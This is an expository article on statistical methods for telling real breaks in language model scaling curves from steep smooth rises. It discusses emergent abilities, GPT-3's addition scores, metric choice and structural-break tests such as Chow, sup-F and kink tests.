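# Statistical tests for a discontinuity in language model scaling curves

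## Scaling curves and claims of sudden ability

Developers usually train several versions of a language model in different sizes, and a plot of their performance against size is called a scaling curve. Many of these curves rise gradually, but on some tasks the small versions all fail and a large one succeeds. Since 2022, researchers have catalogued more than a hundred such cases as "emergent abilities". Whether a given curve contains a real break is a statistical question, because scores are noisy and there are few models to score. Most statistical tests for breaks were designed for long series of measurements over time, while a scaling curve may have only eight points.

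### Scale and loss

Scale means the size of a training effort. Developers measure it in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training data (counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words) or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). For ordinary models, compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, a rule that *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Sizes often range over factors of a hundred or a thousand, so the scale axis is usually logarithmic, with equal distances representing equal multiples.

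A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains by one recipe. Which measure of scale goes on the axis usually matters little within a family, but it can matter a lot across families. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note that DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train. They also note that Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where the much larger GPT-3 stayed near chance. A curve that combines several families can therefore bend for reasons unrelated to scale.

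Even within a model family, two training runs at the same size give different models, because training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) cites work on Atari-playing programs in which changing only the seed made results hard to reproduce.

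The standard measure of a language model's general quality is its loss. Take text that the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm of each, and average. A token with probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 1/100 contributes 4.6, so lower is better. Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula in widest use:

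$$L(N,D)=e+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *e* is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes; researchers estimate the remaining constants from their models. The two fractions are power laws. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the middle term. The formula includes no break, yet Wei and colleagues note that loss curves of this kind span more than seven orders of magnitude.

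Seeing that regularity in small models takes a wide search over hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied these settings. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. A law was visible with 64 combinations, but they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A small model that sits off the curve may therefore just have poor settings.

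### Scores on single tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, called evaluation items. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on multiple-choice items with four options and close to zero when the model has to write out the answer.

According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), loss tracks a model's average usefulness over many tasks but mostly does not allow anyone to predict when a specific skill will appear. Ganguli and colleagues collected examples of sudden gains. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per item, every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A family of Google models that write computer programs went from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the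 previous two orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly. They compare this to the difference between daily weather and seasonal averages.

That makes abrupt curves possible, but not necessarily typical. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the curves for 46 tasks from an earlier study, with loss rather than size on the horizontal axis. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included "breakthrough" curves, which stay low and then rise in an S shape, and curves that got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. The shape also depended on more than the task. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, gave an up-and-down curve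 in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

### The 2022 definition and GPT-3's addition

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They write that performance on a scaling curve stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random.

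Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that academic papers use this definition most. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats it, but cautions that critics attribute the suddenness to the choice of metric. The definition's two sentences state different conditions. A perfectly gradual improvement can satisfy the first if it starts low enough. The second describes the shape of a curve, but gives no numerical threshold for "near random" or for how fast the rise must be.

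Arithmetic in GPT-3 is among the best-known examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models and tested them on 2,000 three-digit addition problems, each with two random numbers from 0 to 999. They gave each model 50 solved examples first and counted only exactly correct answers. Chance level is about 0.1%, the score a model would get by always answering 999, the most common sum. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

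| Parameters | Correct out of 2,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3 | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 9 | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 6 | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 11 | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 15 | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 18 | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 168 | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 1,608 | 80.4% |

Their running text gives 80.2% for the largest model, a difference of four problems. Ganguli and colleagues summarise the same results as under 1% for any model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The figures agree, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model also scored under 1%.

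Published accounts disagree about where the break in arithmetic ability occurs. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, while Brown and colleagues report the significant jump in arithmetic between 13 and 175 billion. In 2024 Quanta Magazine told general readers that GPT-3 could suddenly add at 13 billion parameters. On the items above, the 13-billion-parameter model got eleven out of twelve problems wrong.

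Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so their eight results cannot show whether accuracy rose steadily over that range or stayed near 10% up to 100 billion parameters and then jumped. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is 1.7 to 2.8 times the size of the one before. The largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, and nine tenths of the total rise in accuracy occurs between them. At the earlier spacing, two or three more models would have fitted into the gap.

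### Statistical terms

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that nothing of interest is going on. For the apparently flat part of the addition curve, the null hypothesis could be that the 125-million-parameter and 6.7-billion-parameter models are equally bad at addition, meaning they would score the same on an endless supply of problems.

The two models got 3 and 18 problems right. If they are equally accurate (the null hypothesis), each of those 21 correct answers was as likely to come from one as from the other, like 21 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as lopsided as 18 to 3 would then occur about 1.5 times in a thousand. This is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value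 is below 0.05. Here it is 0.0015, so the part of the curve that looks flat is rising slightly. Accuracy increased sixfold along it, but the increase is hard to see on an axis that runs to 100%.

The same calculation for the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, with 18 and 168 correct answers, gives a p-value far below one in a billion. This shows that the two models differ, but not that the curve has a break, because models of different sizes differ on any rising curve, however smooth. A claim of emergence requires rejecting a harder null hypothesis, that some smooth curve produced all eight scores.

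A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests for language models, has more than 200 tasks. If none of their scaling curves had a break, testing 200 of them at the 0.05 threshold would still produce about ten false positives.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose a model's true accuracy on four-option items is 30%, five points above chance. A test at the 0.05 threshold detects the difference about 20% of the time with 100 items and about 95% of the time with 1,000. Low power weakens the evidence on both sides of the argument over emergence. It can hide above-chance ability, as in this example, and a test that finds no break in a handful of models may have been unlikely to detect one.

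A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8.4% on 2,000 problems has an interval of about 7.2% to 9.6%. This interval accounts for variation from the choice of problems but not from the random seed, which can't be estimated from a single model at each size. Brown and colleagues report similar intervals for an experiment in which people tried to tell model-written news articles from human-written ones. With articles from the largest model, people were right 52% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 54%. That interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the result is consistent with people being unable to tell the difference.

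The residual sum of squares measures how well a curve fits a set of scores by adding up the squared distances between the scores and the curve. Suppose three models at equal steps of scale score 10%, 20% and 60%. The best straight line predicts 5%, 30% and 55%, so it misses by 5, 10 and 5 points, and the sum is 25 + 100 + 25 = 150. For a level line at 30%, the sum is 1,400. A curve with three adjustable numbers, one more than the straight line has, can pass through all three points and bring the sum to zero. This is no evidence for that curve, because three adjustable numbers can match any three scores.

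Likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a particular hypothesis. If a model gets 8 items out of 10 right, the likelihood is 0.30 for a true accuracy of 80% and 0.04 for a true accuracy of 50%, so the result is about seven times as probable under the first hypothesis. For accuracies near zero, likelihood is a better measure of fit than the residual sum of squares. With 2,000 items, the typical random error is about 1.1 percentage points for a model whose accuracy is 50% and only 0.2 points for one at 0.9%. If a curve misses both scores by one point, the miss is within the typical error for the first model but about five times the typical error for the second, yet the residual sum of squares counts them the same.

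On either measure, a curve with a jump somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters and a smooth but steep enough curve can both fit GPT-3's addition scores very closely. What evidence would distinguish a jump from a steep, smooth rise?

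## Jumps, kinks and steep smooth rises

A test needs a formula for each shape it is meant to distinguish. Let *x* be the base-10 logarithm of scale, so one unit of *x* is a tenfold increase in scale. Let *m*(*x*) be the average score of models at that scale over infinitely many evaluation items and seeds.

### Three shapes and their hypotheses

A jump is a break in level. The curve approaches one value just below some scale *c* and a different value just above it:

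$$m(x)=g(x)+\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[x\ge c]$$

Here *g* is a continuous curve, the indicator **1** equals 0 below the breakpoint *c* and 1 at or above it, and δ is the height of the jump. The null hypothesis is δ = 0, and the alternative is δ ≠ 0 at some *c*.

A kink is a break in slope. In the simplest case two straight lines meet at *c*:

$$m(x)=a+bx+\gamma\cdot\max(0,\,x-c)$$

At a kink, the slope changes from *b* below the breakpoint to *b* + γ above it. The null hypothesis is a single straight line (γ = 0), and the alternative is γ ≠ 0. A curve that stays at chance level and then starts to climb has a kink where it leaves chance. Rejecting the straight line does not prove a kink, because a gradual bend can also lead to rejection.

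A steep smooth rise has no break at all. The usual formula is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with floor *f*, ceiling *u*, midpoint *c* and steepness *k*:

$$m(x)=f+\frac{u-f}{1+e^{-k(x-c)}}$$

The curve goes from 10% to 90% of its climb over 4.4/*k* units of *x*. That is a tenfold increase in scale when *k* = 4.4 and a 26% increase when *k* = 44. Every rising sigmoid has some steepness, so the useful null hypothesis is *k* ≤ *k*₀, for some limit *k*₀, and the alternative is *k* > *k*₀. Whoever runs the test has to choose *k*₀ by judging how fast a rise must be to count as sudden.

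As *k* grows, the sigmoid approaches a step. Below *c*, the exponential grows without limit, so the fraction shrinks to zero and the score tends to the floor. Above *c*, the exponential shrinks to zero and the score tends to the ceiling. A model 10% larger than the midpoint scores 55% of the way from floor to ceiling when *k* = 4.4 and 86% when *k* = 44. When *k* = 440, it falls short of the ceiling by only about a hundred-millionth of that distance. All three curves are smooth. For any step and any given set of models, some sigmoid makes almost the same predictions, so a step can never fit noticeably better than the best sigmoid.

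### What finitely many models can establish

This difficulty extends beyond sigmoids. Parameter counts are whole numbers, and a typical model family has fewer than ten sizes. Even if researchers had unlimited items and seeds and knew the average scores at eight sizes exactly, they could not rule out a smooth curve, because one can pass through any finite set of points at different sizes. A polynomial can do this, though it may swing wildly between the points. If the scores never fall as size increases, a smooth curve that never falls can also fit them, with one smooth ramp in each gap and flat stretches elsewhere.

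A smooth curve and a curve with a jump between two neighbouring points can both pass through all the measured points. The two curves give the same value for every model that anyone has trained, so data from those models can't distinguish between them. Statisticians say that such a jump is not identified.

Data can rule out a specified class of smooth curves, such as those that never rise faster than a set number of points per tenfold increase in scale. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rises by 72 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a span of 1.13 in log10 parameters. Any smooth curve through both scores must rise by at least 64 points per tenfold increase somewhere between them. Sampling error on 2,000 problems changes that figure by only about two points. The data therefore rule out a limit of 30 points per tenfold increase, at least for these training runs, but not a limit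 of 100.

If no possible observation separates a jump from a steep enough smooth rise, the dispute over whether the curve is literally discontinuous seems to be only about words. But people who worry about sudden abilities mostly care about the width of the transition, the factor by which scale must grow for the score to complete most of its climb. If a developer triples the scale with each new model and the width is a factor of 100, about four models fall inside the climb, so the developer gets some warning. If the width is a factor of 1.5, the same developer can find the ability absent from one model and complete in the next, and it makes no practical difference whether the curve between them was continuous.

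Data can put an upper bound on the width of a rise. If accuracy never falls with size, GPT-3's accuracy on addition rose from under 1% to over 80% within a 26-fold increase in model size. Five more models, evenly spaced on a log scale between 13 and 175 billion parameters, could have narrowed the bound for the last 72 points to a factor of about 1.5, if that whole rise had fallen between two neighbouring models. Data cannot put a lower bound above zero on the width, because a jump could always lie between two tested sizes.

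A width only means something for a particular score on a particular axis, and researchers can choose both.

### Exact match and the probability of each token

The best-known argument that the choice of score creates sudden abilities came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their model starts with a loss per token on the task, ℓ, that falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, for instance as the power law ℓ = (*N*/*N*₀)^(−α). Since loss is a negative logarithm, the right token has probability *p* = exp(−ℓ). Now score an answer as correct only if all of its *L* tokens are right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

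$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{L}=\exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is untrue, and keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. For an answer of five tokens the formula gives:

| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
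| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, while exact match rises by increasing amounts. The slope of *p*⁵ is 5*p*⁴, so a small gain in *p* adds about ten times as much to exact match when *p* is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

To test this, they queried four GPT-3 models, of 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact match rose sharply on answers of four or five digits. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, improved smoothly on the same outputs. With larger test sets, the small models' exact-match scores were also above chance. They also made an ability appear suddenly in small image-processing networks by counting only the images that a network reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff.

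This is good evidence that the score matters, but four model sizes, the last two a factor of 26 apart, are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump. Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one token away but 7,000 too low.

The formula also gives the expected steepness. Dividing the model size at which exact match reaches 90% by the size at which it reaches 10% gives a width of 22^(1/α). The answer length *L* cancels out, so on a logarithmic axis longer answers move the curve to the right without making it steeper. The climb takes a factor of about 29,000 in parameters with α = 0.3 and a factor of 22 with α = 1. The curve is continuous for every α, although the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides on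 the paper, uses the formula with α = 10 as an example of a curve that can be "very discontinuous". With α = 10, the climb takes only a 36% increase in parameters, but the loss would have to fall ten billionfold for each tenfold increase in parameters.

GPT-3's addition scores allow a rough check of the formula. The negative logarithm of accuracy is *L* times the loss, so comparing two models gives α whatever the value of *L*. α is about 0.08 between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, 0.97 from 6.7 to 13 billion, and 0.93 from 13 to 175 billion. Undoing the effect of exact match therefore leaves a pronounced bend at around 6.7 billion parameters. The bend might be a kink or a gradual change, and lucky guesses by the small models may account for part of it. Exact match combined with a single power law is not enough to explain this curve, but this does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues,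 who use the power law only as an illustration.

### Which shapes survive a change of axis

Replacing each score *y* with *h*(*y*), where *h* is continuous and strictly increasing, cannot create or remove a jump. If the original curve jumps from *a* to *b*, the new curve jumps from *h*(*a*) to *h*(*b*), and these values differ because *h* is strictly increasing. A continuous curve stays continuous because *h* is continuous.

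Rescaling also preserves a kink if *h* is smooth and has a nonzero slope at that score. The slopes on both sides of the kink are multiplied by the slope of *h* there, so unequal slopes stay unequal. The function *p*⁵ has zero slope at *p* = 0, so if the probability of a right token stayed at zero and then began to rise in a straight line, the exact-match curve would have no kink at that point.

Transforming *y* with *h* can change a curve's steepness by any amount, because the slope of *h* can be arbitrarily large or small. For example, the log-odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), turn a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1 into a straight line.

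These rules apply only when the new score is a function of the old one. Accuracy on multiple-choice items is not a function of the average probability of the correct option. Each item scores 0 or 1, so its curve can be a step even when the model's probabilities change smoothly. If thousands of items flip at different scales, their average rises gradually, so a discontinuous metric produces a jump in the average only when many items flip at the same scale.

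The choice of horizontal axis also affects how steep a rise looks. The ReFORM Reading Group mentions cliques in random graphs, a standard mathematical example of an abrupt transition. Suppose each pair among 100 points is joined with probability *q*. The chance that at least one set of three points is fully connected rises from 10% to 90% as *q* goes from about 0.9% to 2.4%. With 1,000 points, the same rise occurs between about 0.09% and 0.24%. The transition is ten times narrower on a linear axis but has the same width on a logarithmic one. For any finite number of points, the chance is a smooth function of *q*.

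### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Replacing parameter count with pretraining loss (the loss on general text that training is meant to reduce) is a bigger change of axis, because a small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a large one trained briefly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved intermediate versions of each model (checkpoints) about every 43 billion tokens and tested them on 12 English and Chinese datasets.

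Plotted against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. Eight tasks improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school-level word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues turn this into a definition, with η as the threshold:

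$$\text{score above chance}=\begin{cases}f(\ell) & \text{if }\ell<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The function *f* increases as the loss ℓ falls. The curve has a kink if *f* starts from zero at the threshold and a jump if it starts higher. The reported gradual climb in scores as loss falls below 2.2 fits a kink. Since loss falls smoothly with model size when the amount of training data is fixed, the kink would also appear on a plot against parameter count.

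Du and colleagues checked MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability that the model gives to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Both metrics improved below the same threshold. The Brier score also improved above it, but Du and colleagues reasonably discount that improvement, because a model can lower its score without knowing anything about the questions. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. However, counting every score worse than 0.75 as no ability puts a corner into the curve by definition, so the probability of the correct option is better evidence.

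Du and colleagues report correlations for these curves rather than tests for a break. They give no estimation procedure or confidence interval for the loss threshold of about 2.2. The rank correlation between score and loss, which would be −1 if every fall in loss brought a higher score, is −0.996 on a trivia task and −0.804 on MMLU. They take the weaker correlation as a sign of emergence, but any curve that starts flat and bends upwards gradually would weaken it too. They trained 28 smaller models, but all of these stayed close to chance on the four tasks. The location of the threshold therefore depends on three training runs, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

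Later work supports plotting performance against loss, with some qualifications. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) still describes emergence as often reflecting a loss threshold. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied small models that have to recall material from earlier in their input. Models of most sizes acquired each ability at the same loss, though in one case the smallest model acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that runs of different sizes fall on one curve when plotted against loss. For GSM8K and similar benchmarks, it replaces accuracy with the probability of the correct answer, which remains informative where accuracy is near chance. The flat stretch on GSM8K may therefore be caused partly by the accuracy metric, and Du and colleagues did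 not try a continuous metric on that task.

Lourie and colleagues call the relationship between loss and task scores "far from absolute". According to their later review, loss does correspond to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. In an experiment described by Berti and colleagues, Elhady and others trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model further on Basque, with 20% English text mixed in for one of them. The two copies reached almost the same loss on Basque text, but the copy trained with English gained eight points of accuracy between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never showed a similar rise. A loss threshold estimated on one mixture of data may therefore not hold for another.

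### A threshold with a predicted width

The mix of training data can also produce a threshold by itself. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters. With the share of biographies fixed, the smaller models recalled almost none of the facts, but accuracy rose quickly to above 60% once models passed a certain size. Validation loss, a continuous metric, also changed abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jump.

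They then held the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies, with three seeds at each setting. Up to a share of 20%, accuracy was 0.4%, about chance level. It averaged 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35%, 40.4% at 40% and 58.1% at 45%. The standard deviation across seeds was about 3 points at the four highest shares. Gu and colleagues call this a phase transition, but the averages look more like a kink or smooth bend followed by a steep climb than like a jump.

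Their theory also predicts the shape of the curve. It describes an ideal learner with limited capacity that uses each unit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. Each additional unit used on web text reduces the loss by less than the one before, while each unit used on biographies reduces it by the same amount. A small learner therefore uses all its capacity on web text. Once another unit would reduce the loss no more on web text than on biographies, all further capacity goes to biographies until the learner has stored every one of them. Plotted against capacity, the loss on biographies is flat, then falls in a straight line, then is flat again, so the curve has two kinks and no jump.

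The distance between the kinks is the amount of information in the biographies. The five facts about each person carry about 46 bits, so the main experiment's 320,000 people account for 14.6 million bits. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, a figure that Gu and colleagues take from earlier experiments, storing them would take 7.3 million parameters. If the threshold were at 70 million parameters, the ideal learner would therefore go from knowing nothing to knowing everything with a 10% increase in size. The models available near that size have 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, so such a ramp would give almost the same scores as a jump. Seeing the ramp would require several models within 10% of each other in size. It may be easier to see in real models, because they seem to climb more slowly than the ideal learner. Even when biographies made up 45% of its training data, the 70-million-parameter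 model recalled only 58% of the facts.

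## Testing for a break when its location is unknown

A theory like that of Gu and colleagues lets researchers predict where a threshold should lie and then look there. Most emergence claims come without such a prediction. Someone notices a sudden rise in a plot, then uses the same scores both to locate the break and as evidence for it. Economists have worked on this problem since 1960, usually with data ordered by time, because they often want to know whether growth or inflation changed course at some unknown date. Their tests also work with data ordered by scale, but most of the theory behind them assumes far more observations than a model family provides.

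### A split chosen in advance

In a made-up family of eight models, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, the scores are 4, 6, 5, 9, 28, 31, 30 and 35%. There seems to be a break between the fourth and fifth models.

The Chow test, which bears the name of the economist Gregory Chow, compares one straight line through all the scores with two separate lines, one for the models below a split and one for those above. The two lines can differ in level, in slope or in both, so the test responds to jumps and kinks alike. They never fit worse than the single line, because they have four coefficients (two intercepts and two slopes) instead of two. The test asks whether they fit better by more than two extra coefficients would gain from noise:

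$$F(s)=\frac{\big(R_1-R_2(s)\big)/2}{R_2(s)/(n-4)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models, *R*₁ is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and *R*₂(*s*) is the total for the two lines when the split comes after model *s*. If the single line is right, *F* is usually around 1.

In the example, the single line climbs 5.2 points per model and leaves a residual sum of 168.8. Below the split, a line climbing 1.4 points per model leaves 4.2, and above it, a line climbing 2.0 points per model leaves 6.0, for a total of 10.2. So *F* = (158.6/2)/(10.2/4) = 31.1. The F table for 2 and 4 degrees of freedom (two extra coefficients, and eight scores minus four coefficients) gives *p* = 0.0037. With two extra coefficients, *p* can also be calculated as (1 + 2*F*/(*n* − 4))^(−(*n* − 4)/2). Both calculations assume that the noise is normally distributed, independent between models and equally large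 at every scale.

*Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that the F table applies when the researcher knows the location of the break. A language model study could meet this condition by testing one model family for a break at the same loss where an earlier study found a threshold in another family. A study that splits the data after the fourth model because the plot rises there does not meet it.

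### Searching every split

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the usual solution to Richard Quandt, who in 1960 suggested computing the test statistic at every possible break date and using the largest value. With the *F* statistic, this is called the sup-F test. The location with the largest *F* is also where the two fitted lines have the smallest sum of squared residuals, so the same search tests for a break and estimates its location.

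Researchers normally leave out locations near either end, where one of the two lines would rest on very few observations. In the example, each side needs at least three models, because a line through two points fits them exactly and gives no information about noise. That leaves three admissible splits:

| Split after | Residual sum, lower line | Residual sum, upper line | *F* | *p* from the F table |
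|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 1.5 | 121.6 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Fourth model | 4.2 | 6.0 | 31.1 | 0.0037 |
| Fifth model | 141.1 | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Because it requires three models on each side of a break, a sup-F test on GPT-3's eight models cannot test some of the most famous proposed breaks. Wei and colleagues put the break in GPT-3's addition performance at 13 billion parameters, and only two of the models are at least that large. Brown and colleagues put it between 13 and 175 billion, with only one model above it.

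The largest *F* is 31.1, but 0.0037 is no longer its p-value, for two related reasons. First, the break's location has no meaning under the null hypothesis. If one straight line produced all the scores, the lines on both sides of any split are the same, so moving the split changes nothing. Ordinary theory for test statistics assumes that the data can determine every parameter, but under the null hypothesis they can't determine the location. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, gives this as the reason why the usual distributions do not apply. Second, the largest of several *F* statistics tends to be larger than any one of them chosen in advance, so comparing it with a table for a single *F* produces too many false positives.

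The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of splits. Here, the corrected p-value is 3 × 0.0037 = 0.011, still below 0.05. The correction is valid however strongly the three statistics depend on one another. It is usually somewhat too strict, because neighbouring splits share most of their data and their false positives therefore tend to occur together.

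Andrews instead worked out the large-sample distribution of the largest statistic. According to the corrected tables in Andrews (2003), when two coefficients may change, *F* has to exceed 2.99 for significance at the 0.05 level if the researcher fixes the split at the midpoint, but 5.86 if the search covers the middle 70% of the data. (The tables list twice these values because they use a different scaling.) A researcher who searched that range but used the 2.99 threshold would get a false positive more than 10% of the time.

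These thresholds are too low for eight models. All three splits in the example lie in the middle 30% of the data, for which Andrews's threshold is 4.9. With eight scores, *F* would have to exceed 6.9 even for a single split chosen in advance. A researcher who used 4.9 would get a false positive between 8% and 25% of the time. The Bonferroni correction for three splits raises the threshold to 13.5, and *F* in the example is well above that too.

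A bootstrap avoids the tables. The researcher fits the single line, keeps its residuals, and makes an artificial curve with no break by adding randomly drawn residuals back to the line. The researcher runs the whole search on this curve, records the largest *F*, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial curves whose largest *F* is at least as high as the real one. Because each artificial curve goes through the same search, the p-value accounts for choosing the break location that gives the largest *F*.

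*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always taking critical values from a bootstrap, even when tables exist. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that sup-F tests with Andrews's critical values perform poorly when the size of the noise varies, as it commonly does in accuracy scores because sampling error is smaller near 0% than near 50%. They propose a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps each residual at its place on the axis and multiplies it by a random number, so that noisy regions stay noisy. With eight models, though, any bootstrap can use only eight residuals.

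### What a rejection means

A corrected p-value of 0.011 is good evidence against the null hypothesis of a single straight line, but not for a jump in particular, because a continuous curve with a steep ramp between the fourth and fifth models leaves the same residual sum of 10.2.

A smooth curve fits nearly as well. A sigmoid with a floor of 5%, a ceiling of 32% and a midpoint halfway between the fourth and fifth models leaves a residual sum of about 16 if the middle 80% of its rise spans 1.26 steps between models. It has four parameters, one fewer than two lines with an adjustable split. If the eight scores lay exactly on this sigmoid, with no noise, the largest *F* would be about 44, higher than for the original data. The sup-F test would then reject the straight line even more firmly, although there is no break. Choosing between a broken line and a smooth curve requires comparing their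 fits directly, for example with AICc or BIC, which penalise extra parameters.

Rescaling the scores changes the null hypothesis too. A straight line in log-odds corresponds to a sigmoid from 0 to 100% in the original scores. The same search on the log-odds of the eight scores again places the split after the fourth model, but *F* is 14.1, and the Bonferroni-corrected p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.047. The evidence against a smooth sigmoid with that floor and ceiling is therefore much weaker than the evidence against a straight line in the original scores.

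Even with a large dataset, an *F* scan may not show whether a change is sharp or continuous. Onnela and Reed-Tsochas (2009), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Influence in Online Systems*, ran one on 2,562 Facebook applications, looking for a change in how the variability of an application's hourly installations grows with its popularity. They found a clear peak but said they could not tell which kind of transition it was. They judged the peak by its height and narrowness, and by comparison with artificial data in which it did not appear, rather than against a critical value.

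### Kinks at an unknown scale

An ability that stays at chance level and then begins to improve calls for a narrower alternative than two separate lines: one line that bends at a single point. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, gives a test for it. For each possible kink location, fit the bent line and record its residual sum. Take the location with the smallest sum, *R*₂, and compute

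$$T=\frac{n\,(R_1-R_2)}{R_2}$$

A straight line has no kink, so the kink location, like the location of a split, drops out of the model when the null hypothesis is true. Hansen therefore uses a bootstrap. Each round multiplies each residual of the straight line by a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, treats the results as artificial scores, refits both curves with a new search for the kink, and recomputes *T*. After about 10,000 rounds, the p-value is the share of artificial values at least as large as the real one.

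The statistician R. B. Davies had found a more general answer in papers of 1977 and 1987. His method treats the test statistic as a curve plotted against the assumed location of the break. The probability that this curve exceeds some height *u* is at most the probability that it starts above *u*, plus the average number of times it crosses *u* from below. A curve that fluctuates more tends to cross more often, so the test needs a higher threshold. The method requires a curve smooth enough for its crossings to be counted. It therefore works for kinks, where the fitted line changes gradually as the kink moves, but not for jumps, where the large-sample version of the curve is jagged at every scale.

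Hansen applied the test to a well-known claim in economics, that growth slows once government debt passes a threshold. In 218 years of United States data, the best-fitting kink was at a debt of 43.8% of annual output. Growth rose slightly with debt below that level and fell with debt above it. *T* was 5.66 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.15, so the test did not reject a straight line. In Hansen's simulations of similar data, a kink as large as the estimated one was significant at the 0.10 level only about 70% of the time. The test could therefore have missed a real kink, even with 218 observations, compared with only eight models for GPT-3.

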